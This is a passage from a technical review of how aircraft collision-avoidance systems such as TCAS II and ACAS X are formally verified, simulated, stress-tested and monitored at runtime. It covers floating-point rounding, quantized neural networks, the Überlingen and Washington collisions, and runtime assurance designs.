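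The toy network used earlier to explain Reluplex shows how a certificate works. Its output y equals x when x is at least zero and −x otherwise, and x lies between −1 and 1. To produce an output of 1.1 or more with x at least zero, three conditions would have to hold together:

y − 1.1 ≥ 0, x − y ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0

Adding them gives −0.1 ≥ 0, which is impossible. The certificate for this case is the list of multipliers that produces the contradiction, here 1, 1 and 1. The case with x below zero has a mirror-image certificate. A proof about a real network needs a list for every case the verifier considered, but the checker still only multiplies and adds. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as fractions and checking them in exact arithmetic, so that rounding in the solver can't produce a false proof.

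Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, already produces proofs of this kind. They can be very large, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes ways to shrink them by 37 to 82 per cent on average, which cut checking time by up to 88 per cent. The tests included the ACAS Xu networks, with four properties for each. One ACAS Xu query either failed at the certification step or ran out of memory. When a check fails, the verifier's answer has no independent support, though the property may still hold.

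The checker must also be trustworthy. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's checker is part of Marabou, and recommends an external checker that has been proved sound. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* reports the first certified checker for neural network verification. The competition organizers hope eventually to require proofs from every tool, which would make disagreements much easier to settle.

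### Why the order of addition matters

Even a perfect certificate describes the network in exact arithmetic, but computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, where adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum.

Just above 2<sup>53</sup>, double precision can store only even whole numbers, so 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 rounds back to 2<sup>53</sup>. This gives

(2<sup>53</sup> + 1) − 2<sup>53</sup> = 0

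(2<sup>53</sup> − 2<sup>53</sup>) + 1 = 1

Single precision reaches the same limit at 2<sup>24</sup>. The expression 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup>, evaluated from left to right, is therefore 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

Each unit in a neural network adds up many products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next.

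### A correct bound that the deployed network breaks

Many verifiers use interval arithmetic to account for their own rounding errors. They replace each number with a range and round the ends outwards, so that the range always contains the exact result. For 2<sup>53</sup> − 2<sup>53</sup> + 1, evaluated from left to right, the range contains only the correct answer, 1. But a deployed program that adds the 1 before subtracting gets 0, which is outside the range.

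Szász and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the deployed program may add numbers in any order, there are always inputs for which a verifier that follows one particular order can compute a range that misses a possible output. More sophisticated methods have the same problem because they behave like interval arithmetic when they add constants. Using more precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because it only brings the result closer to the exact sum, which the deployed program doesn't compute.

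To test this, the team built networks for recognizing handwritten digits that behave differently in different computing environments. Some classified 98 per cent of test images correctly in one environment and about 0.1 per cent in another. The team tried ten configurations of leading verifiers, and each missed the bad behaviour in at least some of the networks.

In 2021, Jia and Rinard exploited rounding to attack verifiers. According to Szász and colleagues, that attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different numerical precision. The newer results show that matching the precision isn't enough.

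### How much this matters for a small avionics network

There is no reason to expect an ordinary network to contain enormous terms that cancel each other. Most units in an ACAS Xu network add 50 products and a constant. If the absolute values of these terms total 100, single-precision rounding can change the sum by at most about 0.0003, whatever the order of addition. Later layers can magnify the error, but it changes the advisory only if the two best scores are nearly tied.

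A simple remedy is for the verifier to prove that the right advisory has the best score by more than the largest possible rounding error. The proof then also covers the deployed network. Szász and colleagues point to another remedy for deterministic environments. If the flight computer always adds numbers in the same known order, with known precision and rounding, a verifier that follows that order gets valid bounds.

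Some of the closed-loop proofs are already partly protected against rounding errors. Julian and Kochenderfer's cell method accounts for every advisory it finds possible in a cell, so the proof still holds if rounding swaps one of those advisories for another. Rounding could still matter in a cell with only one possible advisory if another advisory's score is very close to that one's.

Bak and Tran's rounded controller offers stronger protection because it can reach only a finite list of states. Engineers could run the actual flight code on every state in the list and use the resulting advisories in the proof.

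Some evidence suggests that ordinary networks are affected. The competition's organizers found inputs that violated a property on only some machines, and Szász and colleagues cite Shanmugavelu and colleagues (2025), who created misleading inputs just by reordering operations. But both cases come from a deliberate search for inputs, and neither shows an ACAS Xu network changing its advisory. For the ACAS Xu networks, the errors Bak and Tran found in the advice itself are a much better-established danger than floating-point order.

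### Networks stored in a few bits

Quantization changes a network far more than ordinary rounding does. It stores each weight as a small whole number multiplied by a fixed step, which saves memory and computing time. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) studied ACAS Xu networks at three levels of precision. With 6 bits the step is 1/16, so rounding can change a weight by up to 1/32. With 10 bits the step is 1/256. The quantization also caps values inside the network at just under 4.

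Whole numbers have the same sum in any order, provided the total isn't too large for the computer to store. Quantizing the network to whole numbers can therefore remove the uncertainty caused by the order of addition, but a proof about the original network no longer applies to the quantized one on board.

Debbas and colleagues calculated guaranteed limits on how far the two networks' scores can differ by following a set of inputs through each network separately and subtracting the results. The table gives the average width of these limits over ten networks and all three levels of precision, along with an older method's results. All the input regions surround the same test point, and the distances are fractions of the networks' normalized inputs.

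| Distance from the test point | New method | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.023 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 0.051 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 0.074 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 0.102 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

The limits are valid but quickly become very wide. At a distance of 0.074, the new method's limits hardly change between 6 and 10 bits, although the weight step becomes 16 times smaller. Most of the width must therefore come from the method's approximations, and the true difference may be far smaller. The figures also don't show whether quantization changes any advisory, which depends on the gaps between the scores. For a safety proof, verifying the quantized network itself would be more direct.

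A quantized network can also change after installation if a bit in its memory flips. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight, for example, can change it from 85 to −43. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) treat every weight that might be altered as an unknown and calculate bounds on its possible effects. If the bounds are too loose, they solve an exact optimization problem instead. They tested the method on digit-recognition and ACAS Xu networks with one to four flipped bits, and proved most of the ordinary networks in their benchmark safe from such attacks within the input regions tested.

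Such a proof would cover accidental flips as well as malicious ones. But this design stores the weights as integers and converts them back to floating point for the calculation, so the order of addition can still affect the result.

### From a formula to verified C code

For hand-written formulas, NASA can generate C code together with a proof that the code matches the specification. One test case is DAIDALUS, a library that alerts drones to nearby traffic and suggests manoeuvres. NASA describes it as a reference implementation of the requirements in DO-365, an RTCA standard for detect-and-avoid systems. DAIDALUS is separate from ACAS X and aims to keep aircraft "well clear" of each other, a condition defined by limits on distance and time.

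NASA's researchers proved properties of the algorithms in the theorem prover PVS, assuming exact real numbers. They released the library in Java and C++, and checked those programs against the specification only by testing. Ferreira, Moscato and colleagues, in *A provably correct floating-point implementation of Well Clear Avionics Concepts*, produced a new C version of the module that decides whether two aircraft are well clear:

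1. They simplified the specification and split it into six cases. The cases depend on whether the relative vertical speed is negative, zero or positive, and whether the relative horizontal velocity is zero. PVS confirmed that the six together are equivalent to the original.
2. PRECiSA, an analysis tool described by Titolo, Moscato and colleagues, calculated limits on the rounding error in each case, with certificates that PVS can check.
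3. The code extractor, now called ReFlow, generated C code with annotations that state what each function must return.
4. The team ran Frama-C on the annotated code and proved the resulting conditions in PVS.

PRECiSA timed out on the whole well-clear module, so Ferreira and colleagues split the specification by hand. They also wrote the function that chooses among the six cases and guided the PVS proofs themselves. But Titolo's *Taming Floating-Point Rounding Errors with Proofs* describes the toolchain as fully automatic, and contrasts it with the earlier work on aircraft position reports, which required expertise in each tool.

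The result covers this new C program, not the Java and C++ versions that the standard refers to. It also relies on the tools being correct. The tools partly check one another, since PVS can't prove the conditions if PRECiSA generates code that doesn't match its annotations. *Improving the Safety of Numerical Programs* (Ferreira, 2023) reports that the work uncovered several issues in PRECiSA and that the developers were told about them.

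### A warning when rounding could change a decision

A tiny rounding error can have a large effect when a program uses the computed value to choose between two actions. In one of Ferreira's examples, a program rounds (4/3 − 1) × 3 − 1 down to a whole number and returns 100 if the result is negative, and 1 otherwise. The exact value is zero, so the program should return 1. In double precision the value is about −2.2 × 10<sup>−16</sup>, which rounds down to −1, so the program returns 100.

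DAIDALUS contains a similar decision. One function multiplies two expressions built from the aircraft's relative position and velocity, then chooses a right turn if the product is positive and a left turn otherwise. If the product is close to zero, rounding can reverse the turn, which Ferreira warns could cause a collision. Boldo and Nguyen, in *KB3D*, describe the same weakness in another program for resolving conflicts between aircraft. The program's PVS proof assumes exact calculations, but in practice small values can lead to inconsistent or incorrect turns. Both warnings describe possible failures rather than reported incidents.

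The generated C code refuses to choose when the result is too close to call. Where the specification tests whether a quantity s is positive, the code does this:

```
if s > ε         take the first branch
else if s < −ε   take the second branch
else             return a warning
```

Here ε is a proved limit on the rounding error in s. If the computed value of s is greater than ε, the exact value must be positive, so the code takes the same branch as the specification.

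In Ferreira's main example, the program calculates the time until two aircraft are closest. It divides by v<sub>x</sub>² + v<sub>y</sub>², the square of their relative horizontal speed, so it first tests whether this is positive. When v<sub>x</sub> and v<sub>y</sub> are between 1 and 1,000, ε is about 4.6 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. If the positions are also in that range and the code returns no warning, the calculated time is within about 9.1 × 10<sup>−7</sup> of the exact answer.

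The warning band is so narrow that the code should rarely return a warning, but it does so whenever two aircraft have identical horizontal velocities. The specification handles that case in its second branch, which this code can't reach because a sum of squares is never less than −ε. Splitting the well-clear module into six cases avoids this problem by handling zero relative velocity separately. The choice among the six cases has no warning, because Ferreira assumes that the velocities come directly from sensors and that rounding can't change their signs.

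A warning also doesn't specify which way the drone should turn. The designers still need a rule for what the drone does after a warning, such as keeping the previous advisory, and the safety proof has to include that rule.

The same idea could work for a neural network, with a single test at the final choice of advisory. A ReLU switches branches at zero, where both branches give the same value, so taking the wrong branch adds no more than the rounding error already present. Only at the final choice can a small error change the output abruptly. The software could return a warning whenever the two best scores are so close that rounding error could change their order. This would require a proved bound on the error accumulated through all the layers, and Titolo lists quantized neural networks among the remaining challenges.

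## How do deployed systems fail, and how is their safety judged?

In the best-documented failures of TCAS II, the software worked as designed. At Überlingen in 2002, one crew flew against its advisory, and the designers had assumed that crews would comply when they wrote the rules for reversing an advisory. Near Washington in 2025, TCAS II gave no climb or descend advisory because its designers had ruled these out close to the ground. Regulators judge such systems largely by averages over millions of simulated encounters, which can show that a system prevents far more collisions than it causes but cannot rule out that it causes some.

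### Checking the rules of TCAS II

Formal work on TCAS II began when researchers at the University of California, Irvine, worked backwards from its pseudocode to a precise specification of its rules. *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1992) presented the approach. Their language, RSML, describes a program as a set of states, such as "this intruder is a threat", with exact conditions for moving between them. The specification was about 400 pages long, and the FAA adopted it as the official version, according to *TCAS specification*, a slide from a University of Washington presentation.

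A specification in this form can be checked for contradictions and gaps. In a hypothetical example, one rule reverses an advisory when the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically, and another keeps the advisory when less than ten seconds remain. The rules contradict each other if both conditions are true, and may not specify any action if neither is.

Computer scientists in Washington translated a significant part of the TCAS II specification into the input language of SMV, a model checker, which examines every state that a finite model can reach. Their experiment gave early evidence that model checking could handle a large software specification, but they used version 6.00, from March 1993, which was not the FAA's current version. In a more direct use of a specification, independent reviewers tested the TCAS II software against one written in RSML as part of the software's certification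 (Abdul-Baki, Baldwin and Rudel, 1999).

Checks like these can find ambiguities in the rules and programs that don't follow the rules. They don't show that the rules keep aircraft apart, because consistent rules can still produce bad advice.

### A proof for two obedient pilots

Lygeros and Lynch added the aircraft in *On the Formal Verification of the TCAS Conflict Resolution Algorithms* (1997). Their model includes the motion of the aircraft, the sensors, the choice of advisory, the messages between the two systems, and the pilots. In *Formal Verification of the TCAS Algorithms*, Lygeros, Livadas and Lynch explain that they wanted proofs as well as simulations because even a small change to the algorithm can mean rerunning many simulations.

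The 1997 theorem applies to exactly two aircraft, both with TCAS, that neither turn nor change horizontal speed. Both pilots comply within a known delay. After a limited number of changes, the two systems settle on a climb for one aircraft and a descent for the other. Once the pilots have responded, the proof follows the quantity

S = Δz + (Δv − ε) · T

Here Δz is the height of the climbing aircraft above the descending one, Δv is the difference in vertical speed that the two advisories require, and ε allows for sensor error. T is the time left until the aircraft are closest horizontally. Each second, T falls by one and Δz grows by at least Δv − ε, so S never decreases. At the closest point T is zero, so S equals Δz. So if S is at least the required separation now, the aircraft will be at least that far apart vertically when they pass.

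For example, suppose one aircraft is told to climb and the other to descend, each at 25 feet per second, with ten seconds remaining and the climbing aircraft 100 feet higher. Ignoring sensor error, S is 100 + 50 × 10 = 600 feet. But if the pilot told to climb descends at that rate instead, the gap stays at 100 feet.

Lygeros and Lynch say they had not yet proved that the advisories settle, and they list a pilot who disobeys as a case for future work. At the time, engineers were testing a new version of TCAS II that could reverse its advisories, a feature added mainly because pilots don't always comply. Lygeros and Lynch thought this version needed verification more than the earlier one. Their model already contained the new version's prediction rule, which assumes that the pilot is about to follow the advisory. The theorem assumes that both pilots obey, so it couldn't reveal a problem with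 that rule.

Livadas, Lygeros and Lynch (2000) continued this work in *High-level modeling and analysis of the traffic alert and collision avoidance system*, again modeling the software together with the aircraft, sensors and pilots.

### Two crews that followed the controller

In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after a controller confused their flight numbers. One crew kept descending, as the controller had instructed, despite a TCAS advisory to climb, while the other followed a TCAS advisory to descend. The aircraft missed each other only because of a last-moment manoeuvre by sight, which injured about 100 people. The assumption that pilots would comply with TCAS advisories had failed.

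The same assumption failed on 1 July 2002, when a DHL cargo jet and a Russian passenger jet collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes the sequence. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before the controller finished speaking, TCAS issued advisories for the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL crew followed TCAS and the Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. TCAS strengthened both advisories but never reversed them.

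A reversal would probably have worked. The Russian crew would have received an advisory to descend, which they were already doing, and the DHL crew had shown that they would follow TCAS. But version 7.0 reversed an advisory only under four conditions:

1. The aircraft with the lower transponder address starts the reversal.
2. The software predicts too little separation under the present advisory.
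3. It predicts enough separation after a reversal.
4. The aircraft are at least 100 feet apart vertically.

The Russian aircraft had the lower address. Its software calculated the flight path as if the crew were about to climb, so it predicted a safe pass until the last few seconds. Giving the DHL aircraft the lower address would probably not have changed the outcome. Its software would have detected the danger, but the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically, so the fourth condition would have blocked the reversal.

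The logic was therefore at fault as well as the assumption. Reversals exist largely for encounters where a pilot doesn't comply, but the software checked for these encounters by assuming that the pilot would comply.

Researchers funded by EUROCONTROL proposed that the software predict from an aircraft's actual vertical speed when its recent motion contradicts its advisory, and that it drop the 100-foot condition. Together, these changes would have produced a reversal at Überlingen whichever aircraft had priority. Version 7.1 improved the reversal logic. In some advisories, it also replaced an instruction to adjust vertical speed with "level off", because some pilots had followed the old instruction in the wrong direction.

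Kuchar and Drumm report that the Überlingen accident was one of ten cases, identified by monitoring in Europe, in which one aircraft flew against its advisory, no reversal followed, and the aircraft collided or nearly did. EUROCONTROL estimated that such situations arose in Europe more than 50 times a year and might cause a collision every four years.

The problem could occur even when nobody disobeyed TCAS. Near Boston in April 2005, a pilot followed an advisory to descend while an intruder without TCAS also descended, presumably because its pilot had seen the other aircraft and was trying to avoid it. TCAS reversed the advisory only as the two aircraft passed within 0.3 nautical miles horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

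### How often pilots comply

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where Kuchar and Drumm worked, recorded 1,725 resolution advisories around Boston between June 2005 and January 2006, about one per 116 flight hours. For advisories to climb, they compared pilots' responses with the response TCAS is designed for, which is to begin within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute.

| Response to a climb advisory | Share of cases |
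|---|---|
| As prompt and strong as TCAS assumes | 13 per cent |
| Right direction, but slower or weaker | 63 per cent |
| Wrong direction | 24 per cent |

The model of Jeannin and colleagues assumes that every pilot complies promptly and firmly. On the Boston figures, most responses to climb advisories would fall outside such a model, so proofs based on it would not cover them.

The share of dangerous responses is probably much smaller than 87 per cent. Boston controllers often let pilots keep their distance from other aircraft by sight, including on approaches to parallel runways, and a pilot who can see the other plane may reasonably ignore an advisory. The radar also updated only about every five seconds, too slowly to time a five-second delay precisely. The data are 20 years old and come from one area, so they don't measure compliance today.

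Even so, a pilot who has identified the wrong aircraft by sight may ignore a necessary advisory. Unnecessary alerts make this more likely, and false alerts, like those near Washington in March 2025, give pilots another reason to doubt the system.

### Silence below 900 feet

TCAS II issued no advisory to climb or descend before the January 2025 collision near Washington. It withholds these advisories below 900 feet above the ground when an aircraft is descending, and the jet was on its final approach. The helicopter had no collision avoidance system of its own.

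The jet's crew received a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision, but it consisted only of the words "Traffic, traffic", with no direction or distance. The airline had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and this crew was too busy landing to search carefully for the helicopter. In its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB concludes that TCAS operated as designed but was ineffective because of its activation criteria and altitude limits. A proof that every advisory is safe would not have helped, because it was the operating limits that failed.

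Engineers set the limits because aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger advisories in aircraft about to land. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limits. Investigators asked five of the airline's pilots at what height the advisories stop, and only one knew.

ACAS Xa has the same limits. According to the NTSB, it would have given the traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier but still would not have issued an instruction to climb or descend. MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter at least 100 times for each of several alternatives, with different sensor errors each time.

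| Change | Reduction in NMAC risk in this encounter |
|---|---|
| TCAS II may issue advisories down to 300 feet | More than 65 per cent |
| ACAS Xa may issue advisories down to 300 feet | More than 90 per cent |
| Helicopter carries ACAS Xr, jet keeps TCAS II and its present limits | More than 50 per cent |

ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, is still in development. All the simulated pilots obeyed each initial advisory after exactly five seconds, so real benefits could be smaller. The results also cover only one encounter, and lower limits might cause unnecessary alerts on thousands of normal landings. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate whether lower limits are feasible before requiring them.

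Collision avoidance was also only the last defence to fail. AVweb reported that the main cause was a helicopter route close to a runway approach, with no procedures to reduce the danger. Ground receivers had recorded warning signs, about 15 resolution advisories a month within ten nautical miles of the airport. A national safety-data programme had access to these records but did not actively monitor them before the accident.

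### Millions of simulated encounters

Before a system enters service, regulators judge its safety using flight tests and, for rare events, simulations built around an encounter model. This model describes how aircraft behave when they come close to each other.

Katz and colleagues explain how engineers build encounter models. For ACAS X, engineers extracted encounters from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, then fitted two linked probability models. The first generates a starting situation and preserves relationships in the data, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. The second generates each aircraft's next movement from its present one. If both aircraft are in contact with air traffic control, the encounter model generates their paths jointly, because a controller may already have intervened. For new kinds of aircraft with little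 data, engineers have to rely on expert judgement.

The simulator runs the same encounters with and without the system. The main result is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of an NMAC with the system / probability of an NMAC without it

Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS reduces collision risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews respond. These factors correspond to risk ratios of 0.125 and 0.016.

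Simulations can also compare two systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports results that MIT Lincoln Laboratory presented to the standards body RTCA for a late development version of ACAS Xa.

| Set of encounters | Number | NMACs per 10,000 with TCAS II 7.1 | NMACs per 10,000 with ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20 per cent |
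| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17 per cent |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54 per cent |

Estimating the rate of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) takes many simulated encounters because NMACs are rare. If every encounter in the LLCEM set counts equally, six million encounters with TCAS II contain about 1,300 NMACs, enough to estimate the rate to within about 5 per cent. A sample of 10,000 would contain two or three.

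ACAS Xa was safer on all three encounter sets, and it issued 52 per cent fewer alerts on a separate set. But the safety improvement ranges from 17 to 54 per cent depending on the encounters, so a risk figure is hard to interpret without knowing which set it came from. A national model also gives very little weight to unusual places such as the helicopter route near Washington.

Assumptions about how pilots respond matter at least as much. Suppose a system has a risk ratio of 0.05 when pilots obey it, but one pilot in ten ignores it and faces the same risk as without the system. The overall ratio is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145, almost three times as high.

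### The same ratio with different victims

A risk ratio adds together the NMACs that the system failed to prevent and those that happened only because it intervened. In the following invented example, a million simulated encounters include 1,000 NMACs when neither aircraft has a system.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs that the system fails to prevent | 40 | 10 |
| NMACs that the system causes | 10 | 40 |
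| Total with the system | 50 | 50 |
| Risk ratio | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both designs prevent at least 96 per cent of the original NMACs and reduce the total by 95 per cent, but design B causes four times as many new ones as design A. Suppose engineers change design A so that it fails to prevent only 20 of the original NMACs but causes 20 new ones. Its risk ratio improves from 0.05 to 0.04, although it now causes twice as many NMACs as before. An evaluator has to count unprevented and new NMACs separately to notice this.

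### Searching for the likeliest failures

Random simulation estimates how often a system fails, but it is a slow way to find out how it fails. Lee and colleagues, who were part of the ACAS X validation team, developed adaptive stress testing to search for the most likely path to a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

The search treats the simulator as an opponent that chooses the aircraft's random movements. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains, the ACAS X simulator is too complicated to control movement by movement, so the search picks the seeds of its random number generators instead. Each sequence of seeds produces one encounter, which gets the score

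(sum of log p<sub>t</sub>) + (a bonus for an NMAC, or else minus the closest distance)

where p<sub>t</sub> is the probability density of the random movements at step t. The distance term guides the search towards near misses even before it finds an NMAC. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the NMACs it finds, the search prefers those that need the least unusual flying. It tries many sequences and spends more time on the promising ones.

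The team first tested run 13 of ACAS Xa, the version whose table Jeannin and colleagues had compared with their safe regions. Both aircraft carried the system, the sensors were perfect, and each pilot responded to a first advisory after five seconds and to later ones after three. The search found near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in 18 of 100 starting situations. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none.

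The search deliberately chose unlucky movements, so the 18 per cent is not a failure rate. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so the pilot began to climb from below the intruder. In others, an aircraft flying level accelerated vertically towards the other just before they passed, which left no time for any advisory to work. Most of the NMACs had several causes.

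With three aircraft, the search found NMACs in 25 of 100 situations and exposed a fault in the logic. The systems coordinate in pairs. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others stays level while they climb or descend around it. In rare encounters, all three aircraft receive conflicting messages, so all three get the same instruction and none moves out of the way. The developers were already working on this problem for both TCAS and ACAS X. The comparison with the safe regions could not have found this fault because it modeled only one intruder.

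Lee and colleagues then ran a later version of ACAS Xa and TCAS II 7.1 side by side and searched for encounters that ended in an NMAC under only one of the two systems. They kept the ten best paths for each of 2,700 starting situations.

| | Paths with an NMAC, out of 27,000 | Starting situations they came from |
|---|---|---|
| NMAC with ACAS Xa but not TCAS II | 28 | 10 |
| NMAC with TCAS II but not ACAS Xa | 39 | 22 |

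This agrees with the simulations in which ACAS Xa was safer overall, but it is weaker evidence because the counts depend on how well the search worked in each direction.

One of the 28 paths shows how an advisory can cause an NMAC. Two aircraft approach each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second, and ACAS Xa issues level-off advisories to both. At 70 feet per second, an aircraft travels 350 feet during a five-second delay and another 300 while it levels off at a quarter of gravity, so the two still cross in altitude. ACAS Xa then strengthens its advisories in their original directions, which brings the aircraft back together. In the same encounter, TCAS II issues no advisory, and the aircraft pass without an NMAC.

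TCAS II failed in a similar way when two aircraft met almost head-on at the same altitude. It issued advisories just as they crossed, then reversed them. Because the pilots took time to respond, the aircraft crossed three times before the NMAC.

### Does one counterexample make a system unfit to fly?

RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018, although its developers knew of encounters like these. Lee and colleagues present their results as part of the case for certification. They argue that the NMACs they found with ACAS Xa but not TCAS II were all operationally rare, and that removing some of them would involve a trade-off. If ACAS X alerted early enough to guard against every sudden manoeuvre, it would interrupt many safe flights.

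This is a strong argument when the alternative is a system that fails more often. Grounding ACAS Xa over the 28 paths would leave aircraft with TCAS II, which had about 20 to 120 per cent more NMACs in the simulations above. A counterexample is also little evidence of how often failures occur. For example, a later advisory could resolve many of the 2.3 per cent of cutpoints in run 13.

But the argument depends on knowing how rare the failures are, and that estimate relies on the same encounter model as the risk ratio and the same assumption that pilots follow advisories. An average can also hide failures that the system itself causes. In the tail chase that Bak and Tran found in the ACAS Xu networks, the intruder would have passed at a safe distance if the networks had given no advice. Even when the average is good, engineers should repair the faults they can. TCAS II had a good safety record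 when EUROCONTROL estimated that its reversal logic might contribute to a collision every four years.

A repair needs as much scrutiny as the fault it corrects. Kuchar and Drumm point out that a reversal would bring the aircraft closer together in many encounters, so a rule that would have saved the two aircraft at Überlingen might endanger others. Starting in 2004, the FAA funded Lincoln Laboratory to find out how often the reversal problem occurred in US airspace and how well the European proposal would work.

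## Can monitors and certification carry a proof over to the aircraft?

Monitors and certification can close some of the gaps between a proof and an aircraft, mainly those in the software. A monitor can reject any advisory that the proof doesn't permit, whether it comes from a table or a neural network. It can also detect when an aircraft moves in a way the model rules out, but sometimes too late to prevent an NMAC. Certification adds checks on requirements, code and hardware, but the aviation standard for machine learning was apparently still unfinished in August 2026.

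### Checking each decision against the model

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes how to check during operation that a real system still fits its proved model. The method is to start from a theorem in differential dynamic logic, like the one for ACAS X, and derive formulas that compare one state of the system with the next. A theorem prover removes the loops and differential equations in advance, so the onboard computer only does arithmetic.

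One of these formulas, the controller monitor, checks each decision before it takes effect. For the ACAS X theorem, it would accept a new advisory if

(w<sup>+</sup> = w and v<sub>lo</sub><sup>+</sup> = v<sub>lo</sub>) or Safe(r, h, v, w<sup>+</sup>, v<sub>lo</sub><sup>+</sup>)

The plus signs mark the newly chosen direction and vertical speed, so the system may keep its present advisory or switch to one whose safe region contains the current state.

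In the earlier encounter, the ownship is descending at 25 feet per second and a level intruder is 10,000 feet ahead, closing at 500 feet per second. The intruder is now 260 feet above the ownship, no advisory is in force, and the controller proposes "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". The monitor rejects that advisory because it is safe only if the intruder is less than 220 feet above. A pilot who did the minimum the advisory required would have been 60 feet above the intruder when the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally.

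The monitor then substitutes an advisory that passes the check, such as "Descend at 1,500 feet per minute." This advisory passes because the ownship will be at least 475 feet lower by then, which leaves a vertical gap of at least 735 feet.

The monitor's check doesn't depend on how the controller reached its decision, so it can also guard a neural network. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* uses the same kind of formula before flight, to prove that a network will never need correcting. Six of the eight VerticalCAS networks failed that test. A monitor on board could still intercept their bad advisories if a safe one was available.

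### When the aircraft departs from the model

The controller monitor relies on the aircraft moving as the model predicts. Mitsch and Platzer's model monitor checks this by comparing two successive measurements. If the model allows no motion from the first to the second, the proof no longer applies, and the system switches to a fallback action.

A monitor could help when a pilot disobeys an advisory. If the system has advised a climb and the ownship is still descending after the permitted delay, the monitor detects the mismatch, and the system can evaluate whether to reverse the advisory. The change that researchers proposed to TCAS II after Überlingen works similarly.

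But a model monitor can react to a deviation from the model only after it has happened. Suppose both aircraft are level, with the intruder 150 feet above the ownship, 1,500 feet ahead and closing at 500 feet per second. The advisory "Do not climb" is safe if the intruder flies straight, but the intruder accelerates downwards at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. A monitor with perfect sensors detects the change one second later, when the intruder has descended only 4 feet. The NMAC begins 2.5 seconds after that, but the model allows the pilot five seconds to respond.

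Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which accepts a decision only if the system will still be safe at the next check despite any deviation up to a stated limit. In the encounter with the descending ownship, suppose the intruder might accelerate upwards at 3 feet per second squared for the next second. It could then be climbing at 3 feet per second and end up about 55 feet higher by the time the aircraft are close. The prediction monitor would accept the climb advisory only if the intruder were less than about 164 feet above the ownship, instead of 220.

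This monitor acts early enough, but only against deviations within the limit. With a larger limit, it protects against more intruders but also rejects more harmless advisories. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no monitor could guarantee safety if the real motion could differ from the model without limit.

The monitors are also software. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) generate executable controllers and monitors from a proved model and verify the translation using three theorem provers. They tested the result on commodity robots. Safety still depends on the accuracy of the physical model, which the monitors check as the robot runs.

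### A trusted controller in reserve

Runtime assurance applies the same idea to a whole controller. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, flies the aircraft until a monitor detects a warning condition, and then a simpler, trusted controller takes over. At NASA, Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, formalized this design in a way that lets the untrusted part remain a black box. Their companion paper on drones, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, gives a general rule, proved in PVS. If S is the safety property, M the condition for leaving the untrusted controller in charge, and G a condition from which the trusted controller can take over, the designer has to prove three things:

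1. At the start, S is true, and so is M or G.
2. While the untrusted controller flies, S stays true, and G is true whenever M is false.
3. From any state where G is true, the trusted controller keeps S true however long it flies.

The proof of the second condition has to allow for the time between checks. In one example, a drone meets an intruder head-on in a corridor, and the trusted controller moves the drone sideways. The untrusted controller may stay in charge while the distance to the oncoming intruder is greater than

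D + 2V<sub>max</sub>(τ + √(2D/A))

where D is the required separation, V<sub>max</sub> each drone's top speed, τ the longest time between checks, and A the sideways acceleration. Suppose D is 100 feet, V<sub>max</sub> is 50 feet per second, and A is 8 feet per second squared. Moving 100 feet sideways then takes √(200/8) = 5 seconds. With a check every second, the trusted controller must take over at 100 + 100 × 6 = 700 feet. With a check every four seconds, it must do so at 1,000 feet.

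The proof holds for any decision the untrusted controller makes within its speed limit, but the model assumes that the intruder flies straight down the corridor. If the intruder dodged to the same side as the drone, the trusted manoeuvre could fail. Slagel and colleagues also leave aside the difficulties of deploying runtime assurance in an industrial system.

### Three ways to put safe regions into ACAS X

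In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues were discussing with the ACAS X developers how the system could use the safe regions in flight.

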